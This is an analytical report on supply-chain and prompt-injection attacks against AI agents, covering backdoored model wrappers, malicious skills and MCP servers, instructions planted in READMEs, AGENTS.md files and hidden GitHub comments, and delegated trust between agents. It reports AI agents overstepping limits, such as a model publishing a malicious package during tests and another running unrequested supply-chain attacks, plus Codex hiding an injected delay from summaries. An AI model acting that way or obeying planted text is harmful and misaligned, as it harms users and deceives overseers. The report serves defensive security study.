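Developers can now use a safer file format, safetensors, created by Hugging Face, which stores a model's weights and a description of their layout but no code to run. Since January 2025, PyTorch, the most widely used library for training models, has loaded only plain weights by default. Hugging Face also scans uploaded files for malware and shows which functions a pickle file would call. However, old pickle files remain in circulation, users can override PyTorch's default, and some models need extra Python code from the same download page, which safetensors does not cover. A safe file format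 also does not protect against a backdoor that a model learned in training, because the backdoor consists of ordinary weights.

A model hub concentrates these risks because many developers download components from the same place, often through scripts that fetch a model by name. Much of what a hub offers consists of compressed, fine-tuned or merged copies of well-known models that users have uploaded, and a copy from an unknown account can benefit from the original's reputation. The hub itself can also be attacked, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

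### Clean weights with an altered wrapper

A downloaded model can behave differently from the original even if its weights are unchanged. Models often come with a wrapper script that builds the prompt and formats the answer, and a metadata file that holds the settings. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) considers an attacker who takes a genuine model, changes these two text files and uploads the bundle again.

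The altered wrapper contains an innocent-looking piece of text, the marker. Each time the wrapper runs, it performs a test with two conditions:

allowed = [ HMACₖ(marker) = a ] and [ SHA-256(N(W)) = h ]

W is the wrapper's text, and N removes comments and standardizes spacing. SHA-256 turns the result into a short fingerprint. HMAC fingerprints the marker using a secret key, k, so nobody without the key can produce a match. The metadata file stores the expected values, a and h. When both fingerprints match the expected values, the wrapper changes the model's finished answer, for example by adding text at the start. Otherwise, the user gets the normal answer.

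Arif and colleagues compared this design with simpler ones. A trigger written only in the metadata or only in the wrapper also worked, but anyone reading that file could see it. In the combined version, the metadata contains two meaningless strings of characters and the wrapper doesn't state the trigger. The researchers report that the attack reliably changed the output in tests on fifteen deployments of open and closed models, some of which handled images as well as text. This range is less impressive than it sounds, because the wrapper acts after the model has finished its answer and the choice of model should make little difference.

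The attack also needs a key that is missing from the published files, so somebody has to supply it on the machine where the wrapper runs, for instance through an environment variable. An attacker who has only uploaded a bundle would need an insider to add it or would have to persuade the victim to do so. Any substantive edit to the wrapper changes its fingerprint and disables the attack. A careful reader of the code might also wonder why a formatting script checks a fingerprint before altering an answer, even if they couldn't tell what triggers the change.

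The experiment is more convincing as a criticism of how buyers check models. The weights pass every integrity check because nobody has changed them, and someone who inspects the wrapper and the metadata separately can miss behaviour that depends on both. Arif and colleagues propose software that verifies the wrapper before use and records its behaviour at each run. Their attack could change only the text a user sees, but that could still harm the insurer's customers because claims staff act on the decisions the assistant drafts.

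### Packages published by AI agents

A hacking group carried out the LiteLLM attack, but AI agents can also publish malicious packages. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package to PyPI that ran on 15 systems. That number is far smaller than the LiteLLM figures, but the package reached real machines during what was supposed to be a test.

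The UK AI Security Institute has measured how often models do something similar in simulation. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its assignment, in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had switched off OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse, one of the model's main safeguards, so the figures probably overstate the risk from the public version. They are more relevant to developers who run unreleased models internally, where an agent with publishing credentials could upload its work to a public registry before anyone had reviewed it.

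## Malicious instructions in agent skills and tool servers

Someone who attacks through an agent can sometimes succeed with a few sentences of English, whereas the LiteLLM attackers had to get a computer to run their code. The agent reads a skill or a tool description and may act on it with all the access its user has given it. Anthropic introduced skills in Claude Code, its coding agent, in October 2025, and three months later two public registries listed more than 98,000.

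### How a sentence gains the user's permissions

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way for skills to reach users. A developer writes a text file named SKILL.md, adds scripts if the task needs them, and puts the folder in a public repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The two registries in the study, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, crawl GitHub and list the skills they find, without vetting them. A user searches a registry and installs a skill by copying its folder to their machine. At first the agent usually sees only the skill's name and a short description. When a task seems to call for the skill, the agent opens the full text, which then becomes part of the prompt.

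A coding agent can typically read its user's files and run commands, so the author of a malicious skill doesn't have to break into anything and only has to write down which files to read and which commands to run. Any scripts in the skill's folder also run with the user's privileges. Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, blames the lack of isolation between a skill's instructions and the agent's authority.

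The publisher of an MCP server can release it as a package that runs on the user's machine, or run it on their own computers and give out an address. When an agent connects, the server sends a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and the inputs it needs. The agent's software puts this list into the prompt so that the model can choose a tool. An attacker can hide instructions in a description, which security researchers call tool poisoning, or in the server's replies. In the insurer's case, the repair-price server could return the price of a bumper followed by an instruction to approve the claim. MCP only defines the messages. Island, another security vendor, points out that the program that hosts the model has to decide what to validate and what to allow.

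Users can make an agent ask before it acts, but one approval may cover more than they intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* reports that OX Security connected a malicious server to Claude Code, running Haiku 3.5, an old model. The server first requested a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". It then requested the kind of file that stores passwords, and Claude Code provided it without asking the user again. Anthropic replied that its documentation describes "always allow" as working this way, and that the model's ability to spot malicious content is a best-effort heuristic, not a security boundary. A newer model might have refused the second request, but the permission rule would still have allowed it.

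A skill is easier to read than an MCP server but harder to monitor. Its text stays on the user's disk and normally changes only when someone updates it. But its effect depends on the rest of the conversation, so nobody can predict everything it might cause an agent to do. The vendor Noma Security draws this contrast in a paper covered by Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026). Calls to an MCP server are structured, and a defender can log each request and reply. However, the log records only what passes between the agent and the server, so it can miss damage that a malicious server does after receiving a request.

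### Malicious skills in public registries

Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills in January 2026. They first searched the text and scripts for 14 suspicious patterns, such as reading stored passwords or downloading a script and running it. They also had a language model look for manipulative instructions that a keyword search would miss. This left 4,287 skills. They ran each one in an isolated container for up to 60 seconds, with fake credentials as bait, and recorded its behaviour. Of these, 762 showed at least one warning sign. Two researchers independently reviewed all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16 percent of those collected.

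Most of the malicious content was prose. Of the 632 flaws in the 157 skills, 84.2 percent were in the SKILL.md files and only 8.5 percent in executable code. One attacker copied a legitimate skill for making presentations almost word for word, then added three lines directing the agent to run a "backup" script that uploaded the user's files to the attacker's server.

Liu and colleagues divide the attacks into two types. In 110 skills, which they call data thieves, the attacker had the agent fetch and run a remote script, usually to steal credentials, but did not try to override the agent's other instructions. In 16 skills, the agent hijackers, the attacker overrode those instructions without using a remote script. In another eight, the attacker did both. In one hijacker, an email skill, the attacker told agents to send a hidden copy of every message to an outside address and never to mention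 it.

Liu and colleagues treat the two methods as separate strategies because so few skills combined them. But a single publisher made 85 of the 157 skills. These impersonated 85 different brands and shared 26 identical lines, and 83 of them combined credential theft with a remote script. If none of the 83 also overrode the agent's instructions, removing them would leave about 27 skills that only stole data, 16 that only hijacked the agent and the eight that did both. The statistical case for two separate strategies would be weak. The same publisher accounted for 370 of the 632 flaws, so the figure of 84.2 percent also largely reflects one attacker's habits.

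The collection probably contains more than 157 malicious skills. A 60-second limit is too short to catch a skill that waits for a certain date or a second session, and some malware stays inactive when it detects a test environment. Liu and colleagues ran only a small sample of the 94,093 skills that matched no suspicious pattern. They also left out MCP servers, private skills and skills that people share directly.

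The researchers reviewed 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills they had not confirmed as malicious, to estimate how many attacks they had missed. They judged 1.9 percent to be attacks that needed more than one session, which suggests about 78 such attacks among all 4,130. Another 93.2 percent contained triggers that the test had not set off, which would be roughly 3,850 skills in the whole group. The paper's appendix calls these dormant malware. That label seems too strong, because nobody saw the hidden behaviour run, and of the 605 skills that raised a warning sign but did not convince the reviewers, most were harmless tools such as password managers.

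The registries had removed 147 of the 157 skills by the time Liu and colleagues submitted their paper, and later removed or delisted the other ten. Liu and colleagues count the removals as independent confirmation, but the maintainers had received the researchers' evidence, so the removals are weaker confirmation than a second investigation would be. Liu and colleagues later repeated their count of skills and found about 1.24 million, 12.6 times as many as in the first count.

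Other researchers report much higher shares. Koi (2026), a security vendor, checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, a registry for the open-source personal agent OpenClaw, and found 341 malicious ones. Of these, 335 belonged to a single campaign that Koi named ClawHavoc. The attackers offered cryptocurrency trackers, video summarisers and 29 skills whose names imitated ClawHub's own. Under the heading "Prerequisites", they told readers to first install a helper program, which stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. For Windows users, the program came in a password-protected archive, which antivirus software cannot scan. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports critical security issues in 13.4 percent of skills. Snyk, another vendor, gives the same percentage, apparently from the same study, and puts the number of affected skills at 534.

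| Study | Where | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | skills.rest and skillsmp.com | Skills with confirmed malicious behaviour | 157 of 98,380 (0.16%) |
| Koi, first count | ClawHub | Malicious skills | 341 of 2,857 (11.9%) |
| Koi, 16 February 2026 | ClawHub | Malicious skills | 824 of about 10,700 (7.7%) |
| Snyk | Public skill marketplaces | Skills with at least one critical issue | 534 (13.4%) |

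Much of the difference comes from what each team counted. Snyk's critical issues include exposed passwords, which an author may have left in a skill by mistake, while Liu and colleagues required evidence of deliberate abuse. Koi's first figure largely reflects one campaign flooding a small registry. None of the four percentages measures a user's chance of installing a malicious skill, because unused skills count as much as popular ones.

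### Components that change after approval

In September 2025 Koi reported what it believed was the first malicious MCP server in real use. The server, postmark-mcp, let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. A developer had copied Postmark's open-source project and published it under the same name on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The first 15 versions worked as described. In version 1.0.16 the developer added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address he controlled.

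This attack could work without fooling the model. The agent called the server to send an email, the server sent it and reported success, and a log of the exchange would have looked normal.

Koi estimated that the package affected about 300 organisations, assuming that a fifth of its 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each belonged to a different organisation. Other accounts suggest the incident was smaller. Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* dates the first release to 15 September and the malicious version to two days later, so the package had little time to earn the trust that Koi describes. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* puts total downloads before removal at just over 1,643.

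Many of those downloads may not have come from users. According to Aikido, another security vendor, mirrors and scanners normally download a new package 60 to 100 times on its first day. If each of the 16 versions attracted that much automated traffic, it would account for 960 to 1,600 downloads, which at the high end is nearly the whole total. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but this did not affect copies already running, so the real victims, though possibly few, stayed exposed.

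An attacker made a similar change to a family of skills in July 2026, this time on skills.sh, a registry owned by the cloud company Vercel. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the campaign. On 2 July the attacker copied the whole Paperclip project, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub account with a similar name. By 5 July the copied skills were on skills.sh with their setup documents still clean, and one already showed 2,264 installs.

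On 11 July the attacker added malicious setup instructions in seven places. The main skill files still described legitimate tasks, but the harmful command was in a separate document that agents were supposed to open only to install or start Paperclip. Skill authors often split instructions this way so that an agent loads only what it needs, and here this helped hide the attack. The attacker also described the malicious source as the only supported one and warned agents away from the genuine package. An agent that followed the instructions ran a program that searched more than 100 locations for passwords and keys, then sent the results to the attacker.

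The same attacker published two malicious packages on PyPI that month. Researchers spotted the first in under two hours and the second within one hour. The skills remained available for about three weeks after the change, and Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report. The attacker spread similar password-stealing software through the packages and the skills, and the biggest difference was how quickly somebody noticed. Two packages and one family of skills are too few to compare the registries in general.

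By then skills.sh displayed more than 1.7 million installs for the family. Zenity Labs says that these are not users and that it does not know how many victims there were. Several of the skills showed nearly 300,000 installs each, and six such counts would make up roughly the whole total, so someone who installed the full set could have been counted six times. Not every installation led to a theft, since an agent might never have opened the setup document. TechRadar adds that Zenity found dozens of other dangerous skills and hundreds of empty names that attackers appeared to be keeping for later. Zenity (2026) announced its findings when it launched its own skill-analysis service, so it had a commercial reason to draw attention to them.

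The security company AIR showed in June 2026 that an attacker can change what an agent does without altering the installed skill. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) retraces the experiment from AIR's report and GitHub records. AIR published a skill that promised to design a web page with Stitch, a Google design tool. Its instructions directed the agent to treat the Stitch documentation as the final authority, install anything missing and spare the user the technical details. Hoppe points out that this is sensible guidance for a new tool. The instructions were wrong only in the address they gave for the documentation, which belonged to AIR.

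The Hacker News (2026) reports that the link first led to Google's genuine documentation, and that several security scanners cleared the skill. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script was harmless and only sent the user's email address to AIR. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* says the test reached about 26,000 agents, by AIR's own count.

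Keeping to an approved version would have protected users of postmark-mcp and anyone who had copied the Paperclip skills before 11 July. It would not have stopped AIR's test, because the approved file never changed. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* claims that a flaw in four leading coding agents could let attackers replace a trusted plugin even when the user had fixed it at one version.

A server address can also become malicious without the original publisher's involvement. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OX Security studied 15,465 MCP servers and found 5,095 distinct hostnames, more than 2 percent of which no longer led anywhere. Some were for sale, so a buyer could put a malicious server at an address that agents still have in their settings, much as attackers can buy expired web addresses to poison training data.

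Copies also keep malicious text in circulation after its discovery, because removing a listing from a registry doesn't delete copies elsewhere. In September 2026, AIR's skill was still available in a public collection on GitHub, three months after AIR had explained the trick. Aikido had traced another skill from the same collection, which named a nonexistent package, to 237 repositories, almost all of them direct copies.

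### What marketplaces let in

Marketplaces could stop some malicious servers before anyone installs them, but few seem to try. OX Security submitted a test server, which it calls malicious, to 11 MCP marketplaces. Nine accepted it without review, and only GitHub's managed registry blocked it. OX does not explain in its summary what happened at the eleventh. The test does not show how many people would have installed the server. It was part of a wider argument over whether MCP is unsafe by design, and Anthropic disputes that it is in ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*.

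It can also be hard to find out who is behind a server. OX's larger study, *Plug and Pray*, examined 542,207 npm packages, PyPI packages, MCP servers and skills between July and October 2026. It identified a source owner for 70 percent of the MCP servers, compared with 93 percent of the npm packages, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

OX found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22 percent of the MCP servers it flagged as suspicious, and code that ran during installation or loading in 16 percent. Among flagged skills, 26 percent had prompt injection or tool poisoning and none had such code. Infosecurity Magazine does not say how many components were flagged, and the percentages cover only those components, so they don't show how likely a randomly chosen server or skill is to be malicious. They suggest that a check for harmful installation code would miss most of the flagged skills. OX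 also found instructions to send data out in 44 percent of the flagged skills. Many ordinary jobs involve sending data, and OX apparently did not count every such instruction as an attack, since only 26 percent of the skills were listed as having prompt injection or tool poisoning.

Two other figures are harder to interpret. The article does not make clear whether the 67 percent of servers on publisher-controlled infrastructure are a share of all MCP servers or only of the flagged ones. It also reports that 82 percent "were malicious in their first observed version", which makes sense only as a share of the malicious servers. On that reading, at most 18 percent turned malicious after OX had seen a clean version, so changes after approval would be the less common problem and checking servers before installation could matter more. But the first version OX observed may not have been the first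 published. OX could also easily have missed a hidden code change, like the one in postmark-mcp, on servers that publishers run themselves.

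## Instructions planted in documentation, project files and issue threads

A malicious skill or server can affect an agent only after somebody installs or connects it, but agents also read a lot of text that nobody installs. Suppose a developer at the motor insurer asks a coding agent to set up a framework downloaded from GitHub. The agent opens the README, the document that introduces a project and usually lists its install commands, and runs those commands much as the developer would have. Some may be wrong by accident, for example because they are outdated, but an attacker can also add a malicious one.

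Many coding agents also look for an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in the folder where they start. Developers use these files to record how a project works, for example which tests to run after a change. The agent's software adds the file to the prompt as guidance for the project, so text planted there has more authority than text in an ordinary document.

Issues and pull requests are a third route for planted instructions. An issue is a bug report or request posted on a project's GitHub page, and a pull request is a proposed change to the project's files. On a public project, almost anyone with a GitHub account can submit either. Some projects now run triage agents, which label new issues and look for duplicates, and agents that review pull requests. These agents have to read text written by strangers, and they often have access tokens or can run commands.

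Nakibly and Babo (2026) point out in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* that the likely victim depends on who writes the text. Maintainers write a project's README and visitors' agents read it, so an attacker who wants to plant instructions there must be a maintainer, publish a fake project or get a change past the maintainers. Anyone with an account can post an issue, which the maintainers' own agents then read.

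### How a person and an agent see different text

GitHub stores this text as Markdown, plain text with formatting marks, and converts it into a formatted page for human readers. Most agents receive the stored text, which can include HTML comments that never appear on the page. Authors can also hide text with invisible characters or white lettering on a white background. Some use styling code that GitHub removes but some package registries and documentation sites apply, so a sentence in a README may be visible on GitHub but hidden on those sites.

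Nakibly and Babo found an elaborate example in Google's gemini-cli project. In July 2026 someone posted what looked like a routine bug report about a crash at startup. Below it was an HTML comment, which a maintainer reading the page would not have seen. In the comment, the poster claimed that the project's duplicate-finding agent was in a maintenance mode and told it to encode the project's access token, then copy it into a variable with an innocent name. The encoding would also have defeated GitHub's automatic masking of secrets in logs.

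### The README experiments

An attacker may not need to hide the text if it looks like a normal setup step. Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, measured how often an agent would follow such a step. They collected 500 README files from GitHub projects, 100 for each of five programming languages. In the setup or requirements section of each file, they added an instruction to send a private file to an outside destination, worded to suit the document. Two other people checked that the instruction looked plausible.

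The main tests used Anthropic's computer-use agent, running Claude Sonnet 3.7, now an old model, with access to files, a terminal and the internet. Kao and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the private data reached an outside server. For each experiment, they drew 200 of the files at random three times and averaged the results. Their summary reports success rates of up to 85 percent, which changed little with the programming language or the instruction's position in the file.

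The researchers varied the planted instructions in three ways. The first was wording: a direct command, a suggestion, a request to a team or a company policy. Direct commands succeeded about 84 percent of the time, according to Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026). Suggestions succeeded less often, partly because the agent skipped steps that seemed optional. This gives users little protection, since an attacker can write a direct command.

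The second dimension was the number of links between the README and the instruction. Help Net Security gives a success rate of about 91 percent for instructions two links away, higher than the study's own headline figure. Kao and colleagues also report smaller tests of particular actions, with seven trials per combination. The third dimension, how abstractly the attacker described the action, explains the differences between the rows below.

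| Action requested | In the README | 1 link away | 2 links | 3 links | 4 links | 5 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the file with an exact system command | 6 of 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Upload the file with an application | 6 of 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Email the file to someone | 1 of 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The agent refused email requests far more often, and Kao and colleagues suggest that its safety training covered email better than file transfers. They attribute the decline beyond two links to growing caution, but a longer chain also gives the agent more chances to stop early. With seven trials per cell, a difference of one success could easily be due to chance.

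Kao and colleagues tested seven actions and found that, for all of them, instructions one link away from the README worked at least as often as instructions in the README itself. An attacker could therefore keep instructions within one link without losing effectiveness. This gives little support to the paper's suggestion that letting agents follow only one level of links would greatly reduce the risk.

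In a separate simulation with four other models, the agents tried to use a data-leaking function in 46 to 79 percent of cases. No data could leave the simulation, so these figures are not comparable with the 85 percent. The study also found that neither scanners nor human readers reliably detected the planted steps.

### Instruction files from a dependency and a download

An attacker can also create an instruction file where the project had none. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a demonstration by the company's red team, which attacks systems to test them. The team wrote a small program that printed a greeting, and a malicious library for it to depend on. They then asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to change the greeting.

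When Codex built the program, the library ran too and checked for a setting found in Codex's environment. On other machines it did nothing unusual, but in Codex's environment it wrote an AGENTS.md file. In that file, the team had instructed the agent to ignore the user's request, add a five-minute delay to the program and not mention it. Codex added the delay and left the greeting unchanged. In a code comment, it also asked any AI summariser to leave out the delay, and the pull request summary did not mention it.

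NVIDIA reported this to OpenAI in July 2025. In August, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not add significantly to the risk already posed by a compromised dependency, and decided to make no changes. NVIDIA called this a fair assessment, because the attacker must already be able to run code through the library. In this demonstration the library was also part of the finished program, so it could have caused the delay itself.

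Using the agent did help the attacker hide the delay. It ended up in the project's own source code, where it would remain after someone removed the library. The summary gave no hint of it, so a developer who relied on that instead of reading the changed code would have missed it. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that OpenAI has since hardened its repository workflows and documented AGENTS.md as an untrusted input, after researchers showed that attackers could plant lasting instructions in files they could change through Codex's workflows.

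In October 2026, Forever Security, which sells software for monitoring agents, stopped a customer's coding agent as it tried to install a malicious package called function-color. The instruction came from an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, so the attack did not require a compromised dependency. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* describes the file as a long, dull document that resembled engineering guidelines. The length seems to have helped the attack, since Codex refused a short request to install the package.

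Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever's researchers suspect a website, because common browsers can save a file to Downloads without asking the user. Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) reports that in their reconstruction, the browser saved the file as the visitor left a test page. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* adds that the news site BleepingComputer successfully tested a harmless version of this download. This makes the explanation plausible but doesn't establish what happened on the customer's machine.

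Forever then tested the customer's file on Codex, mostly with a harmless program in place of the real package. In more than 90 percent of attempts, Codex changed its own settings and then installed the package, whatever task the user gave it. The settings applied to the whole computer, so later sessions in other folders also ran the attacker's command. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in folders it treats as trusted, but the Downloads folder becomes trusted once the user has worked there.

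For Claude Code, the researchers wrote a CLAUDE.md file that asked the agent to save a settings change. The change would route the agent's traffic through the researchers' server, which the file described as a company gateway. Claude Code saved the change in about half of the tests, exposing the user's login token. In about a fifth of tests, the researchers could also run code during the same session.

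Help Net Security reports that the researchers found Claude Code much harder to fool. This doesn't follow from the two percentages alone, because the files, the requested actions and the definitions of success all differed. A fair comparison would give both agents equivalent requests under the same permission settings.

OpenAI and Anthropic can change the design of their agents, though Forever argues that they have nothing to patch because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. Claude Code, for example, normally asks a person to approve a settings change like the one in the test, and a company could require approval for every change an agent makes to its own settings.

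According to Forever, about half of its customers had at least occasionally started an agent in their Downloads folder, and Clubic reports more than 1,300 such starts of Claude Code. These figures don't show how many of those customers had a malicious file there.

### A census of hidden attacks on GitHub

Nakibly and Babo set out to count real attempts. Both work at Radware, a security vendor, and Nakibly is also at the Technion, an Israeli university. They collected every public issue and pull request created on GitHub from June to September 2026, about 95.1 million items. They added about 47.6 million items from GH Archive, a partial public record of GitHub activity, for a total of about 142.7 million. The GH Archive items included comments and reviews and went back to August 2025.

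They first tried searching one month of GitHub text for suspicious phrases. Of the 123 candidates left after basic filtering, 116 were false alarms, many from people discussing or testing prompt injection. They then searched for hidden text, whatever it said, and found HTML comments worth examining in 4.9 million items. One language model screened these and a stronger one re-examined the suspicious cases, leaving 13,141. In 7,890 of those, all the hidden text came from the project's own templates, which GitHub copies into new issues and pull requests.

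The researchers reviewed the remaining 5,251 items by hand. They found text meant for AI agents in 2,281 of them, mostly markers that projects had written for their own agents. Only 43 items were attacks, defined as text intended to turn another party's agent against that party. That is about one in 3.3 million of the original items.

The stronger model had labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, but the manual review confirmed only 32 of them. The review also found 11 attacks among the items the model had classed as attempts to influence what an agent writes, which brought the total to 43.

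Of the 43 attacks, 19 aimed to steal secrets such as access tokens, 16 to get the agent to do a side job for the attacker, and eight to forge the agent's verdict, for example by claiming that someone had already approved an issue. One account made 11 of the side-job attacks. It posted the same bait issue in its own projects, asking any agent that worked on the issue to promote the account first. Without those 11, the rate would be about one in 4.5 million.

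Security researchers may have written some of the other attacks, since six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack works. Nakibly and Babo still counted these six because the same services can receive real secrets. They excluded clearly labelled, harmless tests.

On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact, including some in issues that maintainers had closed. Closing an issue does not delete its text, so an agent that searches old issues can still read the attack.

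The researchers also checked the READMEs of the two million projects with the most stars, which are users' bookmarks. Four contained attacks, with two different messages each appearing in an original project and a renamed copy. In one case, the project's lead developer had hidden an encoded instruction telling language models to buy a cryptocurrency token. The researchers also checked 250,000 newly created projects and found no attacks.

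### Replaying the attacks

To find out whether the 43 attacks could work, Nakibly and Babo gave each one to five recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each model played the kind of agent the attacker had targeted, with imitation tools that recorded its requests without carrying them out. The smallest and fastest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, followed eight of the attacks (19 percent) at least in part, while the other four models followed none.

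Seven of the eight successes involved triage agents. Projects have good reason to use a small, cheap model for triage, because the agent runs on every new issue. Attempts to forge a verdict also succeeded against Luna more often (four of eight) than attempts to steal secrets (four of 19).

Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer to 22 of the 43 items, so it avoided the attack but also left the legitimate task undone. It still gave no answer to six after the researchers removed the hidden comments. The replay was also limited because it allowed each model only one response to each item, so an attack that needed several steps could not finish.

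No model followed an attack once the researchers had stripped out the HTML comments. This was almost certain, because all 43 attacks were inside HTML comments, so stripping the comments deleted them. The result supports removing hidden text written by strangers before an agent reads it. It does not show that the models would resist the same instructions if they were visible, and Kao and colleagues tested visible instructions.

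An agent may also resist an instruction in one place but follow one in another. NVIDIA researchers found that Cursor, an AI code editor, blocked a malicious command in an issue but installed a malicious package from a pull request.

### Why laboratory rates and real-world rates differ

The chance that a given document causes harm is roughly a product of four probabilities:

P(harm) = P(document contains an attack) × P(an agent reads it) × P(the agent complies) × P(the action succeeds)

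Each factor after the first assumes the earlier steps have happened. The census estimates the first factor for hidden text on GitHub. Kao and colleagues planted the attack themselves and made sure an agent read it, so their 85 percent covers only the last two factors. Multiplying 85 percent by the census figure of one in 3.3 million would give about one in 3.9 million, but the result would not describe any real situation, because Kao and colleagues used visible README instructions and the census counted hidden attacks.

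The gap between 85 percent in the README study and zero for four models in the replay also does not show that the problem is solved in newer models. The real attackers often wrote crude override commands, while Kao and colleagues wrote plausible setup steps. The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked* (2026) reports that researchers at the AI Now Institute used an ordinary-looking README note to get much newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to run a hidden program.

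The average across GitHub is also a poor guide to the risk for projects that attackers prefer. Of the 43 attacks, 19 targeted projects belonging to six AI and software companies, and nine named the real tools or output fields of the project's agent, so the attackers had apparently studied how it worked. The gemini-cli project received four. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in a single sequence, and the latest of the four was number 28,901, so the project received at least one attack for about every 7,200 items. That is more than 400 times the average of one in 3.3 million. Four is a small number, and the project stands out because attackers chose it, but its maintainers would greatly underestimate their risk if they relied on the average.

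The count of 43 is also a minimum. Nakibly and Babo left out visible text, code, commit messages (the notes attached to saved changes) and instruction files. They had only a partial sample of comments, and in August 2026 GH Archive recorded only about 2 percent of GitHub's new issues. Their models may have filtered out some attacks before anyone could review them.

The census would have missed both AGENTS.md files even if it had included instruction files from public projects. NVIDIA's library created its file in a temporary environment during a build, and the file in the Forever case was on a customer's computer. Google Cloud describes another kind of file that the census did not cover, a project settings file disguised as part of a coding test. A code editor reads this file when the user opens the folder, and the attacker had written it to make the user's machine download and run code.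 Security engines did not detect it for several days, and Google has linked it to a known group of attackers.

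## Instructions passed from one agent to another

A project can limit the harm from planted text by giving few permissions to any agent that reads it. This works less well if that agent can pass messages to another agent with wider permissions. Suppose the motor insurer splits its claims assistant into an intake agent, which writes summaries of claimants' letters, and a payments agent, which reads the summaries and sends money. The payments agent trusts the summaries because they come from another of the insurer's agents. A claimant who gets one sentence copied into a summary can therefore give instructions to an agent they cannot contact directly.

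With delegated trust, the second agent trusts the message because it trusts the sender, even though the sender may only be repeating what an outsider wrote. Verifying the sender's identity doesn't help, because the summary does come from the intake agent.

### The Google repository

*I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes a case of delegated trust in the public GitHub repository for Google's Agent Development Kit for Python, a toolkit for building agents. Lisichkin's employer, the vendor Pillar Security, calls this the first practical case of agent-to-agent exploitation in a real production system, though Lisichkin ran the attack in a replica of the repository.

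The repository had a triage agent that could read new pull requests, label them and comment on them. Other agents had wider permissions and started only when a trusted account, such as a collaborator's, posted a comment beginning with a certain phrase. They took the rest of the comment as their instructions. But Google's developers had the triage agent post through adk-bot, an ordinary user account with collaborator status, so its comments passed a check meant for trusted people.

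Lisichkin's first attempts failed because the triage agent kept to the project's contribution guidelines and ignored his instructions. He then wrote a pull request that met the guidelines and presented the hand-off to the privileged agent as a normal part of triage. The triage agent posted the comment he wanted, and the privileged agent started and followed the instructions in it. The privileged agent could also run shell commands because nobody had restricted its tools.

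An attacker with this access could steal the agent's GitHub token. The attacker could not use the token to change the code, but could use it to edit other people's comments, submit reviews and change labels. In Lisichkin's scenario, the attacker submits a pull request that mixes a genuine fix with malicious code, and waits for a collaborator to assign a reviewer. The attacker then opens a second pull request containing the planted instruction. The hijacked agent rewrites the collaborator's comment on the first pull request as an endorsement, adds a favourable review and removes the request for a human reviewer.

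Google declined to pay a reward because a maintainer would still have to merge the malicious code, so the attack depended on deceiving a person. It did credit Lisichkin and harden the repository. Lisichkin agrees that Google's human safeguards would have protected the code. But he argues that a public triage agent, a maintainers-only agent and limited tokens are each reasonable, while combining them creates a danger that reviewing each part separately would miss. Google's argument also relies on the person the attack is designed to mislead. A maintainer who trusts the forged review instead of rereading the code before merging might miss the attack. Testing in a replica does not show how often real maintainers would be fooled.

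The same weakness soon reappeared. The project added an agent that analysed issues from outsiders, and another that wrote code to fix an issue when a trusted account posted a command. The first agent commented as adk-bot, which was a trusted account, so an attacker could make it post the command. Lisichkin reported this on 5 June 2026, three days after his first report, and showed that an attacker could steal the bot's long-lived token. He could not tell from outside whether the token allowed changes to the main code. Google judged that the impact was reduced because code had to pass another internal review before it entered the codebase. The affected workflows were gone by 2 July.

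### Hidden markers that projects write for their own agents

The agents in Google's repository passed instructions through visible comments, but agents in some other projects communicate through hidden HTML comments. Nakibly and Babo had not planned to study these coordination markers in their census of hidden text, but the markers made up 1,519 of the 2,281 findings (67 percent) and appeared in 178 projects.

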